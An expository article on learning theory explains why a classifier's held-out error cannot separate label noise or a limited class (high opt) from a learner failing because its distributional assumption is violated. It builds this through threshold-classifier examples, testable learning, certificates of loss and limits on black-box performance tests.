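# Whether held-out error can diagnose why a learned classifier fails

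## Agnostic learning, distributional assumptions and what held-out data measure

Held-out error is the fraction of labelled examples kept out of training that a trained classifier gets wrong. It is the standard estimate of how the classifier will do on new data of the same kind, and a good one. When the error is high, the person who trained the classifier usually wants to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. If no classifier of the chosen kind does much better on these data, the remedy is to change the kind of classifier or the measurements it uses. If a much better classifier of that kind exists, the algorithm may have missed it because its guarantee covers only inputs with a particular distribution and these inputs have a different one. In that case, the remedy is to change the algorithm.

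Computational learning theory, which studies what algorithms can learn from data and how much data and computation they need, has precise terms for both situations. Much of the work on telling them apart belongs to testable learning, a line of research that began with *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022).

### Labelled examples, error and opt

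A labelled example is a pair (x, y), where the input x is a list of n numbers and the label y is +1 or −1. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of papayas, where x records a fruit's colour and softness and y records whether it is tasty. The examples come independently from one unknown distribution D over such pairs. The marginal of D is the distribution of the inputs alone, which here is how often each combination of colour and softness occurs.

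A classifier h assigns a label to every possible input. Its error, err(h), is the probability that h(x) differs from y on a fresh pair (x, y) from D. The concept class is a fixed set of classifiers, and the learner is judged against the best one in it. The most common concept class is the class of halfspaces, or linear classifiers. A halfspace has a weight vector w and a threshold t, and it labels x by the sign of w·x + t, so points on one side of a hyperplane get +1 and points on the other get −1.

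Write opt for the lowest error that any classifier in the concept class has on D. Then for whatever classifier h a learner returns,

err(h) = opt + excess error,

where the excess error is simply err(h) − opt. As arithmetic this is trivial. It is useful because the two terms have different sources. The value of opt depends on the data distribution and the concept class, and it would be the same for every learner. The excess error depends on what this particular learner did with its sample.

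The Bayes error measures the noise in the labels. It is the lowest error any classifier can achieve, inside the concept class or outside it, so it is at most opt and can be much lower. Suppose there are four equally likely inputs, the corners (±1, ±1) of a square, and the label is the product of the two coordinates, reversed at random with probability 0.1. The Bayes error is 0.1, because no classifier can do better than multiplying the coordinates. No straight line separates the two positive corners from the two negative ones, so the best halfspace matches the product at only three corners. For halfspaces, opt is therefore ¾ × 0.1 + ¼ × 0.9 = 0.3, of which label noise accounts for 0.1.

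The same example shows that excess error can be negative. A learner is called proper if its output must belong to the concept class, and improper if it need not. An improper learner that returned "multiply the coordinates" would have error 0.1 and excess error −0.2 relative to halfspaces. Every learner's error is at least the Bayes error, but only a proper learner's error is guaranteed to be at least opt.

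### What an agnostic learner guarantees

Agnostic learning drops every assumption about how the labels arise. The model goes back to work by Haussler in 1992 and by Kearns, Schapire and Sellie in 1994, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) notes, and it asks only that the learner do almost as well as the best member of the class. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan give the definition in the form that matters here. An algorithm is an agnostic (ε, δ)-learner for a concept class, relative to a given marginal, if the following holds for every distribution D with that marginal: from independent labelled examples of D, the algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier h such that

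err(h) ≤ opt + ε.

ε caps the excess error, and δ caps the probability that an unlucky training sample leads to a larger excess. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, training has at least a 95% chance of producing a classifier whose error is at most one percentage point above opt.

The definition places no restriction on the labels, which may be noisy, corrupted by an adversary, or unrelated to the inputs. For halfspaces, opt can therefore be anything from 0 to ½, and a learner can meet the guarantee while returning a classifier that is wrong 40% of the time. (In the older "realizable" setting, some member of the class fits the labels perfectly, so opt is 0.) However, the guarantee covers only distributions with the stated marginal on the inputs. If the inputs have some other distribution, the algorithm still runs and outputs a classifier, with no sign that the assumption has failed.

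### Why the guarantee needs an assumption about the inputs

For halfspaces, researchers make such an assumption because of running time. If the marginal is a standard Gaussian (every coordinate an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1), the best known algorithms take time n^Õ(1/ε²), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. For any fixed ε, this is polynomial in the dimension n. Nobody knows a comparably fast algorithm that works for all marginals. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan noted in 2022 that decades of research had not produced even a 2^o(n) algorithm, and recent work such as *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (Racca, Sanyal and Singhal, 2026) still treats the unrestricted problem as computationally hard.

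Kalai and colleagues introduced L1 polynomial regression in 2008. It remains the standard tool for efficient agnostic learning under distributional assumptions, and *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (2026) calls it the "de facto only" one. The algorithm fits a low-degree polynomial q to the labels by minimising the average of |q(x) − y| over the training sample. It then picks a cut-off between −1 and 1 and labels an input +1 when q(x) exceeds the cut-off.

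The method's error is close to opt, the error of the best halfspace f, if some polynomial p of the chosen degree is close to f on average, meaning that the mean of |p(x) − f(x)| is at most ε. The labels are ±1, so f differs from y by exactly 2 wherever it is wrong, and the mean of |f(x) − y| is 2·opt. By the triangle inequality, the mean of |p(x) − y| is at most 2·opt + ε. The fitted polynomial q does at least as well as p, apart from sampling error. If the cut-off is chosen uniformly at random, it misclassifies a given x with probability at most |q(x) − y|/2. The expected error is therefore at most opt + ε/2, and at least one cut-off does no worse than that average.

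This argument places no restriction on the labels. It uses the marginal only in the claim that p is close to f on average, since that average is taken over the inputs. A halfspace is a step function that jumps from −1 to +1 at its hyperplane. A polynomial can follow the step closely except in a thin band around the jump, where it has to climb gradually, and far from the origin, where polynomials grow without limit. A Gaussian marginal puts little probability in either region, so degree O(1/ε²) is enough. If the marginal instead puts much of its probability in the band or far from the origin, the halfspace may have no good low-degree approximation. The bound opt + ε/2 then no longer follows, and the excess error can be large.

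The degree also explains the running time, because the regression has to fit every coefficient, and a polynomial of fixed degree k in n variables has on the order of n^k of them. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (Tikhonov and Vasilyan, 2026) obtains the same dependence on n, n^O(1/ε²), for a proper learner, which outputs a halfspace instead of a thresholded polynomial. The paper also cites lower bounds of n^Ω(1/ε²) for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages, so the exponent probably cannot be much lower.

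The algorithm is fast in theory but often not in practice. In n = 100 dimensions with ε = 0.1, and taking the hidden constant in the degree to be 1, the polynomial has degree 100 and roughly 10^59 coefficients. The algorithm is practical only when ε is large or there are few dimensions. Even so, its guarantee is relative to opt and holds for arbitrary labels.

Without an assumption on the marginal, some richer classes cannot be learned from any finite number of examples, regardless of running time. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan mention convex sets, where the classifier assigns one label inside a convex region and the other outside. If the inputs are spread around a circle, any finite selection of them is the exact set of corners of some polygon, and that polygon contains no other point of the circle. The labels seen so far therefore give no information about the label of a new point. Under a Gaussian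 marginal, convex sets can be learned, though slowly, in time n^Õ(√n/ε⁴).

### Two meanings of "hard"

The phrase "hard class" is ambiguous. Someone who blames a bad classifier on a hard class means that every member of the class has high error on these data, that is, opt is high. A complexity theorist usually means that finding a good member takes too much computation, even when opt is low.

A high opt and a computationally hard learning problem can each occur without the other. If the labels are fair coin flips, every classifier has error ½, so opt is ½, but learning is trivial because any classifier is as good as any other. For intersections of two halfspaces with noise-free labels, opt is 0, but for decades no known algorithm could find a good classifier in time 2^o(n) when the inputs were arbitrary. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) gave the first such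 algorithm, and its running time is still exponential in roughly the square root of n. For a single halfspace with noise-free labels, opt is 0 and linear programming finds a good halfspace in polynomial time under any marginal.

For diagnosing a failed classifier, "hard" has to mean high opt. Computational difficulty matters indirectly, because it led the algorithm's designers to rely on an assumption about the inputs, and so the algorithm can miss a good classifier even when one exists.

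### What a held-out set measures

Suppose now that a learner has returned h, and that m fresh labelled examples from D are available. On each of them h is either right or wrong, and it is wrong with probability err(h), independently of the others. Course notes from Georgia Tech treat each mistake in this way, as the toss of a biased coin, and apply Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value:

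Pr[ |held-out error − err(h)| ≥ t ] ≤ 2·exp(−2mt²).

To get within 0.01 with 95% confidence, we set t = 0.01 and require the right-hand side to be at most 0.05. This gives m ≥ ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,500 examples. This figure is conservative because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every m and every error rate; the usual normal approximation gives about 9,600. Halving t to 0.005 quadruples the Hoeffding requirement to about 74,000.

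The formula does not depend on the dimension n, the marginal, the concept class or the learning algorithm. The same 18,500 examples are enough for a halfspace in ten dimensions or a polynomial with a million coefficients, whether the inputs are Gaussian or follow any other distribution. Held-out error therefore remains accurate even when an agnostic learner's guarantee no longer holds.

The guarantee requires h to be fixed before anyone looks at the held-out labels. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia call this the golden rule of machine learning: the test set must not influence training in any way, or its error stops being an unbiased estimate. Limited reuse is possible with a larger held-out set. For example, to compare 100 finished classifiers on one set, with all 100 estimates within 0.01 at once, one can divide the 5% risk among them, which raises the requirement to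 about 41,500 examples.

The fresh examples must also come from the same D as the training data. This requirement is separate from the assumption about the marginal, which concerns the shape of D, for instance whether the inputs are Gaussian. That assumption can fail even when training and held-out data come from the same distribution. If a sensor rounds every reading to a coarse grid, both samples are equally far from Gaussian, and comparing them would reveal no difference. A change in the data between training and use is a different fault, with its own remedies. The problem here involves a single distribution, and the question is whether the learner can handle it.

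In the identity err(h) = opt + excess error, the held-out set estimates err(h) very well but neither term on the right. Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari (2022), in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning*, call this a major and often overlooked issue with agnostic learning. Because the agnostic model assumes nothing about the labels, it gives no advance estimate of opt that could be subtracted from the held-out error to find the excess error. A million held-out examples would estimate err(h) to within about 0.0014, but how much of it is opt and how much is excess error would be just as unknown as it was with 18,500.

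## How the same held-out error can have two causes

In their remarks on cross-validation, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan explain why a user cannot decide whether to trust a learner by checking whether its held-out error, measured on fresh labelled examples, is low enough. Suppose the learner runs with ε = 0.01, so that its error should be at most one percentage point above opt, and the held-out error is near 0.25. Some classifier in the concept class may be almost perfect, and the learner missed it because the inputs do not have the distribution it relies on. Or the inputs may be exactly as assumed, and every classifier in the class errs at least 24% of the time.

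A held-out error of 0.25 can occur whether the learner has failed or succeeded. A check on the learner should reject if the class contains an almost perfect classifier. It should accept if every classifier in the class errs at least 24% of the time, because the learner has then met its guarantee.

The point is slightly older than testable learning. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, discuss a client who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. They note that a classifier with a 15% error rate could be "amazingly-good" compared with the rest of its class, or very poor. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, describes a seller who wants $1,000,000 for a model with 80% accuracy on a validation set. Whether the buyer should accept depends on how well the best classifier in the class would do, which validation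 accuracy does not measure.

### The argument as a proof

A tester is an algorithm that examines data from the unknown distribution D and accepts or rejects. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan require two properties. Completeness means that the tester accepts with probability at least 3/4 if the inputs have the assumed distribution, whatever the labels are. Soundness, which they call composability, means that if the tester accepts data from D with probability at least 1/4, the learner's error on D is at most opt + ε with probability at least 1 − δ over its training sample.

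Now consider a tester that uses only the number of mistakes the trained classifier makes on m fresh examples. It may also toss coins of its own. Suppose there are two data distributions, P and Q, on which the learner's output has error exactly 0.25. On P, the inputs violate the assumption and opt is 0. On Q, the inputs satisfy the assumption and opt is at least 0.24. Then:

1. Each held-out example is a coin toss that comes up "wrong" with probability 0.25, so the number of mistakes has the same binomial distribution under P and Q.
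2. The tester therefore accepts with the same probability, p, under P and Q.
3. The inputs of Q satisfy the assumption, so completeness requires p ≥ 3/4.
4. The learner's error on P is 0.25, far above opt + ε = 0.01, so soundness requires p < 1/4.

No p satisfies both conditions, so no such tester exists. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan show that any two constants strictly between 0 and 1 can replace 1/4 and 3/4, provided the larger is used for completeness. The errors under P and Q also need not match in every training run. If they differ with probability η, the two acceptance probabilities differ by at most η, and the requirements still conflict as long as η is below ½.

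The proof does depend on the existence of a pair like P and Q. For a learner that succeeds on every marginal there is no P, and a tester that always accepts is both sound and complete. The argument therefore applies to learners whose guarantee really does need its assumption. (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan also have a stronger argument, from lower bounds on running time, that rules out every cheap general-purpose method of building testers, cross-validation included.)

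### Two data distributions with the same error

Threshold classifiers on the interval [0, 1] are enough to build such a pair. A classifier with cut-off t labels an input x as +1 if x ≥ t and −1 otherwise, so it is a halfspace in one dimension. The learner tries the 101 cut-offs 0, 0.01, 0.02, …, 1 and keeps the one that makes the fewest training mistakes, choosing the smallest if several tie.

When the inputs are uniform on [0, 1], this is a good agnostic learner. Some grid point is within 0.005 of the best cut-off. The classifiers with these two cut-offs disagree only on inputs between them, and a uniform input lands there with probability at most 0.005, so restricting the search to the grid adds at most 0.005 to the error. By Hoeffding's inequality, with a 5% risk of failure divided among the 101 cut-offs, about 665,000 training examples bring every cut-off's training error within 0.0025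 of its true error. Choosing the cut-off with the lowest training error then adds at most another 0.005. The total excess error is at most 0.01 for any labels, so the learner meets the agnostic guarantee with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 relative to the uniform marginal.

In **Case A**, the inputs are uniform on [0.50, 0.51). The label is +1 exactly when x ≥ 0.5075, with no noise, so the cut-off 0.5075 makes no mistakes and opt = 0. However, all the inputs lie between the neighbouring grid points 0.50 and 0.51. A grid cut-off of 0.50 or less labels every input +1 and errs on the 75% of inputs below 0.5075. A grid cut-off of 0.51 or more labels every input −1 and errs on the other 25%. The learner returns 0.51, with error 0.25.

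The returned cut-off is 0.0025 away from the perfect one. With uniform inputs, this gap would produce an error of 0.0025. In Case A the inputs are 100 times as dense around the cut-off, so the same gap produces an error of 0.25. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) describes the learner's behaviour as "completely undefined" when the distribution lacks the assumed property.

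**Case B.** The inputs are uniform on [0, 1], as the learner assumes. The label is +1 when x ≥ 0.51 and −1 otherwise, but noise flips it with probability 0.25, independently for each example. No classifier can have error below 0.25 on these labels, and the cut-off 0.51 achieves it, so opt = 0.25.

A cut-off at distance d from 0.51 has error 0.25 + d/2, because it is wrong with probability 0.75 instead of 0.25 on inputs between the two. The nearest alternatives on the grid, 0.50 and 0.52, therefore have error 0.255. About 6,650 of the 665,000 training inputs fall between 0.51 and each of these alternatives, and 0.51 matches about three quarters of their labels. The learner is therefore almost certain to return 0.51, which has error 0.25.

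| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | uniform on [0.50, 0.51) | uniform on [0, 1] |
| Labels | change sign at 0.5075, no noise | change sign at 0.51, 25% noise |
| Cut-off the learner returns | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Error of that cut-off | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| opt | 0 | 0.25 |
| Excess error | 0.25 | 0 |
| Correct decision for a tester | reject | accept |

The learner returns the same classifier in both cases, so inspecting the classifier alongside its error rate would not help tell them apart. Comparing the training error with the held-out error, as practitioners often do to detect overfitting, would not help either. The cut-off 0.51 misclassifies about 25% of the training examples in both cases, so there is almost no gap between training and held-out error. In Case A the class contains a perfect classifier, so it would be wrong to conclude that the class is too simple for the data, which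 is the usual interpretation of a high training error with no gap.

The two cases need different remedies. In Case A, trying the training inputs as cut-offs instead of a fixed grid would reduce the error almost to 0. In Case B, all of the error is label noise, so only better measurements or cleaner labels would reduce it, not a different algorithm or a richer class.

A high opt can also arise without noise. Suppose the inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the label is +1 on [0.25, 0.5) and on [0.75, 1], and −1 elsewhere. The best cut-offs are 0.25 and 0.75, and each misclassifies a quarter of the inputs. The held-out error is again 0.25 and the excess error 0, but a class that allowed three changes of sign would contain a perfect classifier.

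A tester that rejects every error above 0.01 would keep the user from trusting the learner in Case A, but it would also reject in Case B. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan suggest that after a rejection the user can fall back on a slow learner that works for every marginal. In Case B that learner would take longer and find no better classifier. For thresholds the extra running time would be small, since a fast learner for arbitrary inputs exists. For halfspaces in many dimensions with arbitrary labels, the known alternatives that drop the assumption are far slower, so an unnecessary rejection would add a lot of running time.

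### Whether more held-out data would help

A larger held-out set makes the error estimate more precise, but the estimate converges to 0.25 in both Case A and Case B, so no amount of held-out data can distinguish them.

Every held-out error between 0.01 and 0.5 is compatible with both causes. Case A has held-out error v if the true change of sign is at 0.51 − 0.01v. The learner still returns 0.51, and opt is still 0. Case B has the same held-out error if the noise rate is v, which makes opt equal to v. In real data, different causes would probably produce slightly different error rates instead of the exact match here, and one can distinguish 0.250 from 0.251 with a large enough held-out set. But this would help only someone who knew which rate went with which cause.

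Goldwasser and colleagues explain that opt is harder to estimate than the error of a single classifier because it depends on the errors of all the classifiers in the class, which may be large and complicated.

### Whether retraining would help

A bad result might come from an unlucky training sample. Cross-validation reduces the effect of luck by splitting the data into K parts, training K times with a different part left out each time, and averaging the errors on the left-out parts. However, this average does not estimate opt.

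Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, distinguish the error of a particular trained classifier, err(h), from the algorithm's average error over random training sets of a given size, E[err(h)]. People often treat the two as the same. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for linear regression by ordinary least squares, cross-validation estimates the average error more accurately than it estimates the error of the particular fitted model.

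Averaging leaves the original difficulty in place. Opt is the same for every training set, so

E[err(h)] = opt + E[excess error],

and an estimate of the left-hand side does not determine either term on the right. In Case A, retraining on fresh data gives the cut-off 0.51 and the error 0.25 almost every time. In Case B it does the same. The average is 0.25 in both cases, with almost no variation between runs. Retraining can expose errors that come from an unlucky sample, but the error in Case A comes from the spacing of the grid, which is the same in every run. Plotting the error against the size of the training set would not reveal the cause either, since both curves level off at 0.25.

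A simulation by Bates and colleagues shows the difference between estimating a classifier's error and knowing the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve. They generated 90 observations of 1,000 features and set the signal strength so that the Bayes error was 20%. They then fitted a logistic regression and computed standard cross-validation intervals for its error. The intervals should have missed the true error 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. The researchers knew the Bayes error because they had built the data themselves. With real data, an analyst would have the cross-validated error but not the Bayes error, and even a corrected interval would describe only the error of the fitted models.

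The average error is also harder to estimate than the error of a single classifier. Luo and Barber study black-box tests, which can run the learning algorithm on any data sets they construct but cannot examine its code. They prove that such tests have very limited power to establish that the average error is below a given level unless the available data are many times larger than the training set. Evaluating one trained classifier requires only a reasonably large held-out set. Repeated training can therefore require much more data, and the result still combines opt and excess error.

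### What the rest of the labelled sample adds

The proof applies only to testers that reduce the held-out set to a count of mistakes. The set also contains the inputs and their labels, and in the threshold example, ten inputs are enough to tell the cases apart, even without labels. In Case A all ten lie in [0.50, 0.51), which would happen with probability 10⁻²⁰ if the inputs were uniform on [0, 1]. The mistakes also differ, since every mistake in Case A is an input at or above 0.5075 with label +1, while the mistakes in Case B are spread evenly over [0, 1] and involve both labels.

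Rubinfeld and Vasilyan call a tester label-oblivious if it uses only the inputs and label-aware if it also uses the labels. Their definition permits both kinds, but they prefer label-oblivious testers where possible, partly because the resulting guarantee is easier to interpret.

Labels can provide direct evidence that opt is high. Goldwasser and colleagues show this for the same class of thresholds, using what they call a certificate of loss. The certificate consists of a point c, the +1 labels to its left, and the −1 labels to its right. A cut-off at or below c misclassifies all of those −1 labels, and a cut-off at or above c misclassifies all of those +1 labels. Every threshold's error is therefore at least the smaller of the two groups' probabilities.

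In Case B, taking c = 0.51 gives +1 labels with probability 0.51 × 0.25 ≈ 0.128 on the left and −1 labels with probability 0.49 × 0.25 ≈ 0.123 on the right. This proves that opt is at least 0.12, so at least about half of the held-out error is unavoidable within the class. In Case A, no +1 label lies to the left of any −1 label, so no choice of c gives a bound above 0. The certificate distinguishes the two cases, but it does not prove that the learner in Case B is within 0.01 of opt. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that when the inputs have a continuous distribution, some certificate always gives a lower bound of at least half of opt, though the best bound may be no higher than that.

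Unlabelled inputs can be less informative than the ten points in Case A suggest. In *Relatively Smart*, Dughmi and Pour (2026) study when unlabelled inputs are enough to certify a learner's error, assuming some classifier in the class fits the labels perfectly. In one example there are N possible inputs, and each classifier in the class gives the same label to all but at most √N of them. The learner always predicts the label it saw most often in training. If the input distribution is uniform, the learner's expected error is on the order of 1/√N, even after a single training example, but the error can be large if the distribution puts much of its probability on the exceptional inputs.

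Certifying the small error requires ruling out such marginals, and Dughmi and Pour show that this takes on the order of √N unlabelled inputs. With a million possible inputs, the learner can reach an error of roughly 0.001 from one labelled example, but confirming this without labels takes roughly a thousand inputs. Labels make the confirmation easy because opt is 0 in this setting, so the held-out error equals the excess error.

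## When held-out error does settle the question

Held-out error can be enough even when opt is known only approximately. If an analyst knows that opt lies between two numbers, b and a, the identity err(h) = opt + excess error gives

err(h) − a ≤ excess error ≤ err(h) − b.

The held-out set supplies err(h), up to a small sampling error, so the excess error lies in an interval of width a − b.

### Bounds on opt

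Error rates are never negative, so b = 0 is always a valid lower bound on opt, and the excess error is at most err(h). A low enough error therefore shows that the learner succeeded, whatever the marginal. Suppose ε = 0.05 and the classifier is wrong on 3% of 18,500 held-out examples. With 95% confidence, its true error is at most 0.04, so it is within 0.05 of opt and there is no need to test the inputs. The inputs may still violate the learner's assumption, in which case the learner had no guarantee of doing well and might do worse on the next training run.

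If the best classifier in the class has error at most a, then an error above a + ε proves failure, because the excess error must be above ε. If some classifier in the class fits the labels perfectly, then a = 0, and any error above ε proves failure. For this reason Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, call noise-free labels a trivial case of testable learning, where a fresh labelled sample is enough to validate the classifier. If the labels come from a classifier in the class, except for at most 5% that are corrupted, then a = 0.05. With ε = 0.01, any error above 0.06 proves failure.

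Such a proof does not fully identify the cause. Even when the inputs have the assumed distribution, an unlucky training sample can make the learner fail, with probability up to δ. With δ = 0.05, three failures in a row on independent training samples have probability at most 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. After three such failures, the remaining explanations are inputs that violate the assumption, a mistake in the code, or a wrong value of a. The last is easy to overlook. An analyst who believed the labels in Case B of the threshold example were noise-free would conclude that the learner had failed, although its excess error is 0.

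A lower bound b caps the excess error. If b = 0.20 and the held-out error is 0.25, the excess error is at most 0.05. Repeated labels for the same input can provide such a bound, and so can a certificate of loss. In Case B, the certificate gave b = 0.12, which limits the excess error to 0.13.

Sometimes a and b coincide. Suppose a member of the class determines the labels, and noise then flips each one independently with a known probability η below ½. Then opt = η, by the same argument as in Case B. In that case, someone who knew the noise rate was exactly 25% could conclude from the held-out error alone that the excess error was 0.

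### Rival classifiers

Every classifier g in the concept class gives an upper bound on opt, because opt is at most err(g). Taking a = err(g) shows that

excess error of h ≥ err(h) − err(g).

A rival with a lower error therefore proves that part of h's error was avoidable within the class. In Case A, where the learner returned the cut-off 0.51 with error 0.25, the cut-off 0.507 errs only on the 5% of inputs between 0.507 and 0.5075, so the excess error is at least 0.20. A small held-out set is enough to show that the rival is better. On 200 examples the two cut-offs disagree about 60 times, and 0.507 is right in about 50 of those. If they were equally accurate, the chance of 0.507 being right in 50 or more of 60 disagreements would be below one in ten million. To show that the learner missed its guarantee, the rival's error has to be lower than h's by more than ε, with some allowance for sampling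 error.

The easiest classifier to compare against is one that gives every input the same label. The class of halfspaces contains both constant classifiers, so opt is at most the frequency of the rarer label. If 10% of the labels are +1 and a halfspace learner outputs a classifier with error 0.25, that classifier's excess error is at least 0.15.

The rival classifier has to belong to the learner's hypothesis class. When the label is a noisy product of two coordinates, multiplying the coordinates predicts it better than any halfspace does, but this does not show that a halfspace learner failed. The analyst also has to choose the rival without looking at the held-out labels, or account for the number of rivals tried.

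Failing to find a better classifier in the class doesn't show that none exists unless the search covered the whole class. Such a search is feasible for cut-offs on a line. For halfspaces in many dimensions with arbitrary labels, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan point out that the faster learners an analyst might try instead usually rely on distributional assumptions too. Those assumptions may fail on the same data. In Case A, every learner restricted to the same grid of cut-offs would have error of at least 0.25, however many were tried.

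### Deploying a classifier and judging an algorithm

Someone deciding whether to use a classifier may not need to know opt. If the application tolerates 5% mistakes, a held-out error of 3% is acceptable and one of 25% is not, however well the best classifier in the class could do. If the current procedure is wrong 30% of the time, a classifier with 25% error is an improvement even if most of that error is excess. Opt matters when they then decide whether to spend money on a different algorithm or on better measurements. It also matters if a supplier has promised a near-optimal classifier instead of an accurate one.

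Luo and Barber's distinction between a classifier's error and an algorithm's average error also matters here. An analyst who plans to deploy a trained classifier needs only that classifier's error. One held-out set can estimate the errors of both h and a rival classifier, which is enough to compare the two. A researcher who proposes a new learning algorithm is making a claim about its average error, and it is much harder to conclude that the rival's algorithm is better in general.

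Their limit on black-box tests, which cannot inspect the algorithm's code, is quantitative. Let R be the algorithm's average error when it trains on s examples, and let N be the number of labelled examples available in total. A test tries to certify that R is below some level τ. It has to be valid without assumptions, which means that whenever R is in fact at least τ, the test certifies with probability at most α, for every algorithm and every data distribution. Luo and Barber prove that if there are infinitely many possible examples, the probability that such a test certifies an algorithm with R < τ is at most

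α · (1 + (τ′ − R)/(R_max − τ′))^(N/s).

Here R_max is the highest error any classifier can have on the distribution, which is 1 when the labels are noise-free. The bound applies when τ′ = τ·(1 + (1/α − 1)/N) is below R_max. When N is large, τ′ is only slightly above τ.

For example, if labels are noise-free, α = 0.05, τ = 0.25 and the algorithm's average error is 0.20, N must be at least about 43 times s for the test to have an 80% chance of certifying the algorithm. If the algorithm trains on 665,000 examples, as the threshold learner did, the test needs more than 28 million examples. Estimating the error of one trained classifier to within 0.01 takes 18,500 examples in addition to its training data.

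More elaborate resampling cannot help much when data are scarce. One simple test divides the data into batches of s + 1 examples, trains on s examples from each batch, checks the prediction on the remaining one, and counts the mistakes across batches. When there are only a few batches, this is almost as powerful as any black-box test can be. With a single batch and τ = ½, it certifies even a perfect algorithm with probability only 2α. The same limit holds even if we assume that the algorithm is stable, meaning that removing one training example changes its losses little on average. The exception is an algorithm so stable that nearly every run produces a classifier with the same error, in which case evaluating one classifier is enough.

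### What common diagnostics show

A large gap between training error and held-out error is evidence of overfitting, meaning that the classifier has fitted details of the training sample that do not recur in new data. But the gap can differ from the excess error. Suppose a learner in Case B copies the label of the nearest training input. Its training error is 0. On a new input, it is wrong whenever noise has flipped either the copied label or the new input's label, but not both. This happens with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. The gap is therefore 0.375, but opt is 0.25, so the excess error relative to thresholds is 0.125. In Case A, the gap is close to 0 and the excess error is 0.25.

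The gap does bound the excess error in one situation, when the learner always finds the classifier in the class with the fewest training mistakes. Its training error is then no higher than that of the best classifier in the class, whose training error is close to opt. The learner's training error is therefore a lower bound b on opt, up to sampling error, and the excess error is at most the gap, under any marginal. Few efficient learners meet this condition. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, note that exact minimisation of training error is NP-hard even for very simple classes. The learner in Case A minimises training error only over its 101 grid points, so its training error of 0.25 is not a lower bound on opt.

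A learning curve plots average held-out error against the number of training examples. If the curve is still falling, more data will probably help. For a learner that outputs members of the class, a fall also proves that there was excess error at the smaller sample size, because opt does not depend on sample size. If the curve is flat, more data of the same kind will not help much, at least over the range plotted, but the remaining error may not be opt.

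The curve for Case A looks normal. The learner's average error is 0.375 with one training example, about 0.30 with five and about 0.252 with 25, and then it settles at 0.25. If an analyst fits a formula such as c + k·s^(−β) to these points, the constant c estimates the algorithm's limiting error, which includes any excess error that more data cannot remove. In Case A, it would be wrong to read c as the noise in the labels or the limit of the class.

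Luo and Barber's limit also applies to learning curves, because each point is an estimate of an algorithm's average error. With a fixed supply of labelled data, the ratio N/s falls as the training size s grows, so the average error is hardest to certify at the training sizes closest to the one the analyst intends to use.

Another common check is to refit with a richer class. If the richer classifier has a clearly lower held-out error, label noise cannot account for all of the original error. However, the improvement does not show whether the original class was too simple. In Case A, a nearest-neighbour classifier reduces the error from 0.25 to almost 0, even though the best threshold has no error. It achieves the same reduction in the earlier noise-free example whose labels change sign three times, where thresholds are too simple and the best one has error 0.25.

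If the richer fit does not reduce the error, noise may be the cause, but the new learner may also depend on the same assumption as the old one. A class that allows three sign changes but is restricted to the same grid still has error 0.25 in Case A, because all the inputs lie between two neighbouring grid points. A richer fit is conclusive if it produces a rival to h. For example, a decision tree that makes a single split on one coordinate is itself a halfspace, so the analyst can compare its error directly with that of h.

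### When the fresh data come from a different source

So far the held-out examples have come from the same distribution as the training data. But a classifier may do well at the hospital that supplied its training data and badly at another. If its error on fresh labelled examples is high at both hospitals, the change of hospital is not the main problem. If the error is 0.03 at the old hospital and 0.25 at the new one, the change matters, but the error at the new hospital is still the sum of opt and excess error for the new distribution. The new hospital's labels may be noisier, which raises opt, or more of its patients may be of kinds on which the classifier was always unreliable, which raises the excess error. The bounds above also apply to the new hospital's data, and a rival classifier trained on its labels can prove excess error there.

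Often the new source provides inputs but no labels, so the classifier's error there can't be measured. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan introduced testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, to handle this. The learner receives labelled examples from the old source and unlabelled inputs from the new one, then either rejects, or accepts and returns a classifier. If it accepts, and some classifier in the class being learned fits the labels of both sources perfectly, the returned classifier's error on the new source must be at most ε. If the two sources have the same input distribution, the learner must accept. Each requirement must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The old source's input distribution has to be a specified one, such as a Gaussian, but the new source's can be anything.

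Thresholds show how this can work without new labels. Suppose the training inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the labels are noise-free, the largest input labelled −1 is 0.507 and the smallest labelled +1 is 0.508. The true cut-off and the learner's both lie in this gap, so they can disagree only on inputs there. If the new inputs are also uniform on [0, 1], 0.1% of them fall in the gap, so a learner with ε = 0.01 can accept. If the new inputs are uniform on [0.50, 0.51), 10% fall in the gap, so it rejects.

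Klivans and colleagues call this gap the disagreement region. For halfspaces through the origin, it is a thin wedge around the hyperplane. For more complicated classes, they compare moments, which are averages of products of input coordinates. The learner rejects if the low-degree moments of the new inputs differ from those of the assumed marginal. Otherwise, it fits a low-degree polynomial to the old labels by least squares and classifies by the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, polynomials that are close on the old inputs are also close on the new ones. For a single halfspace with Gaussian training inputs and noise-free labels, a combination of the two methods runs in time n^O(log(1/ε)).

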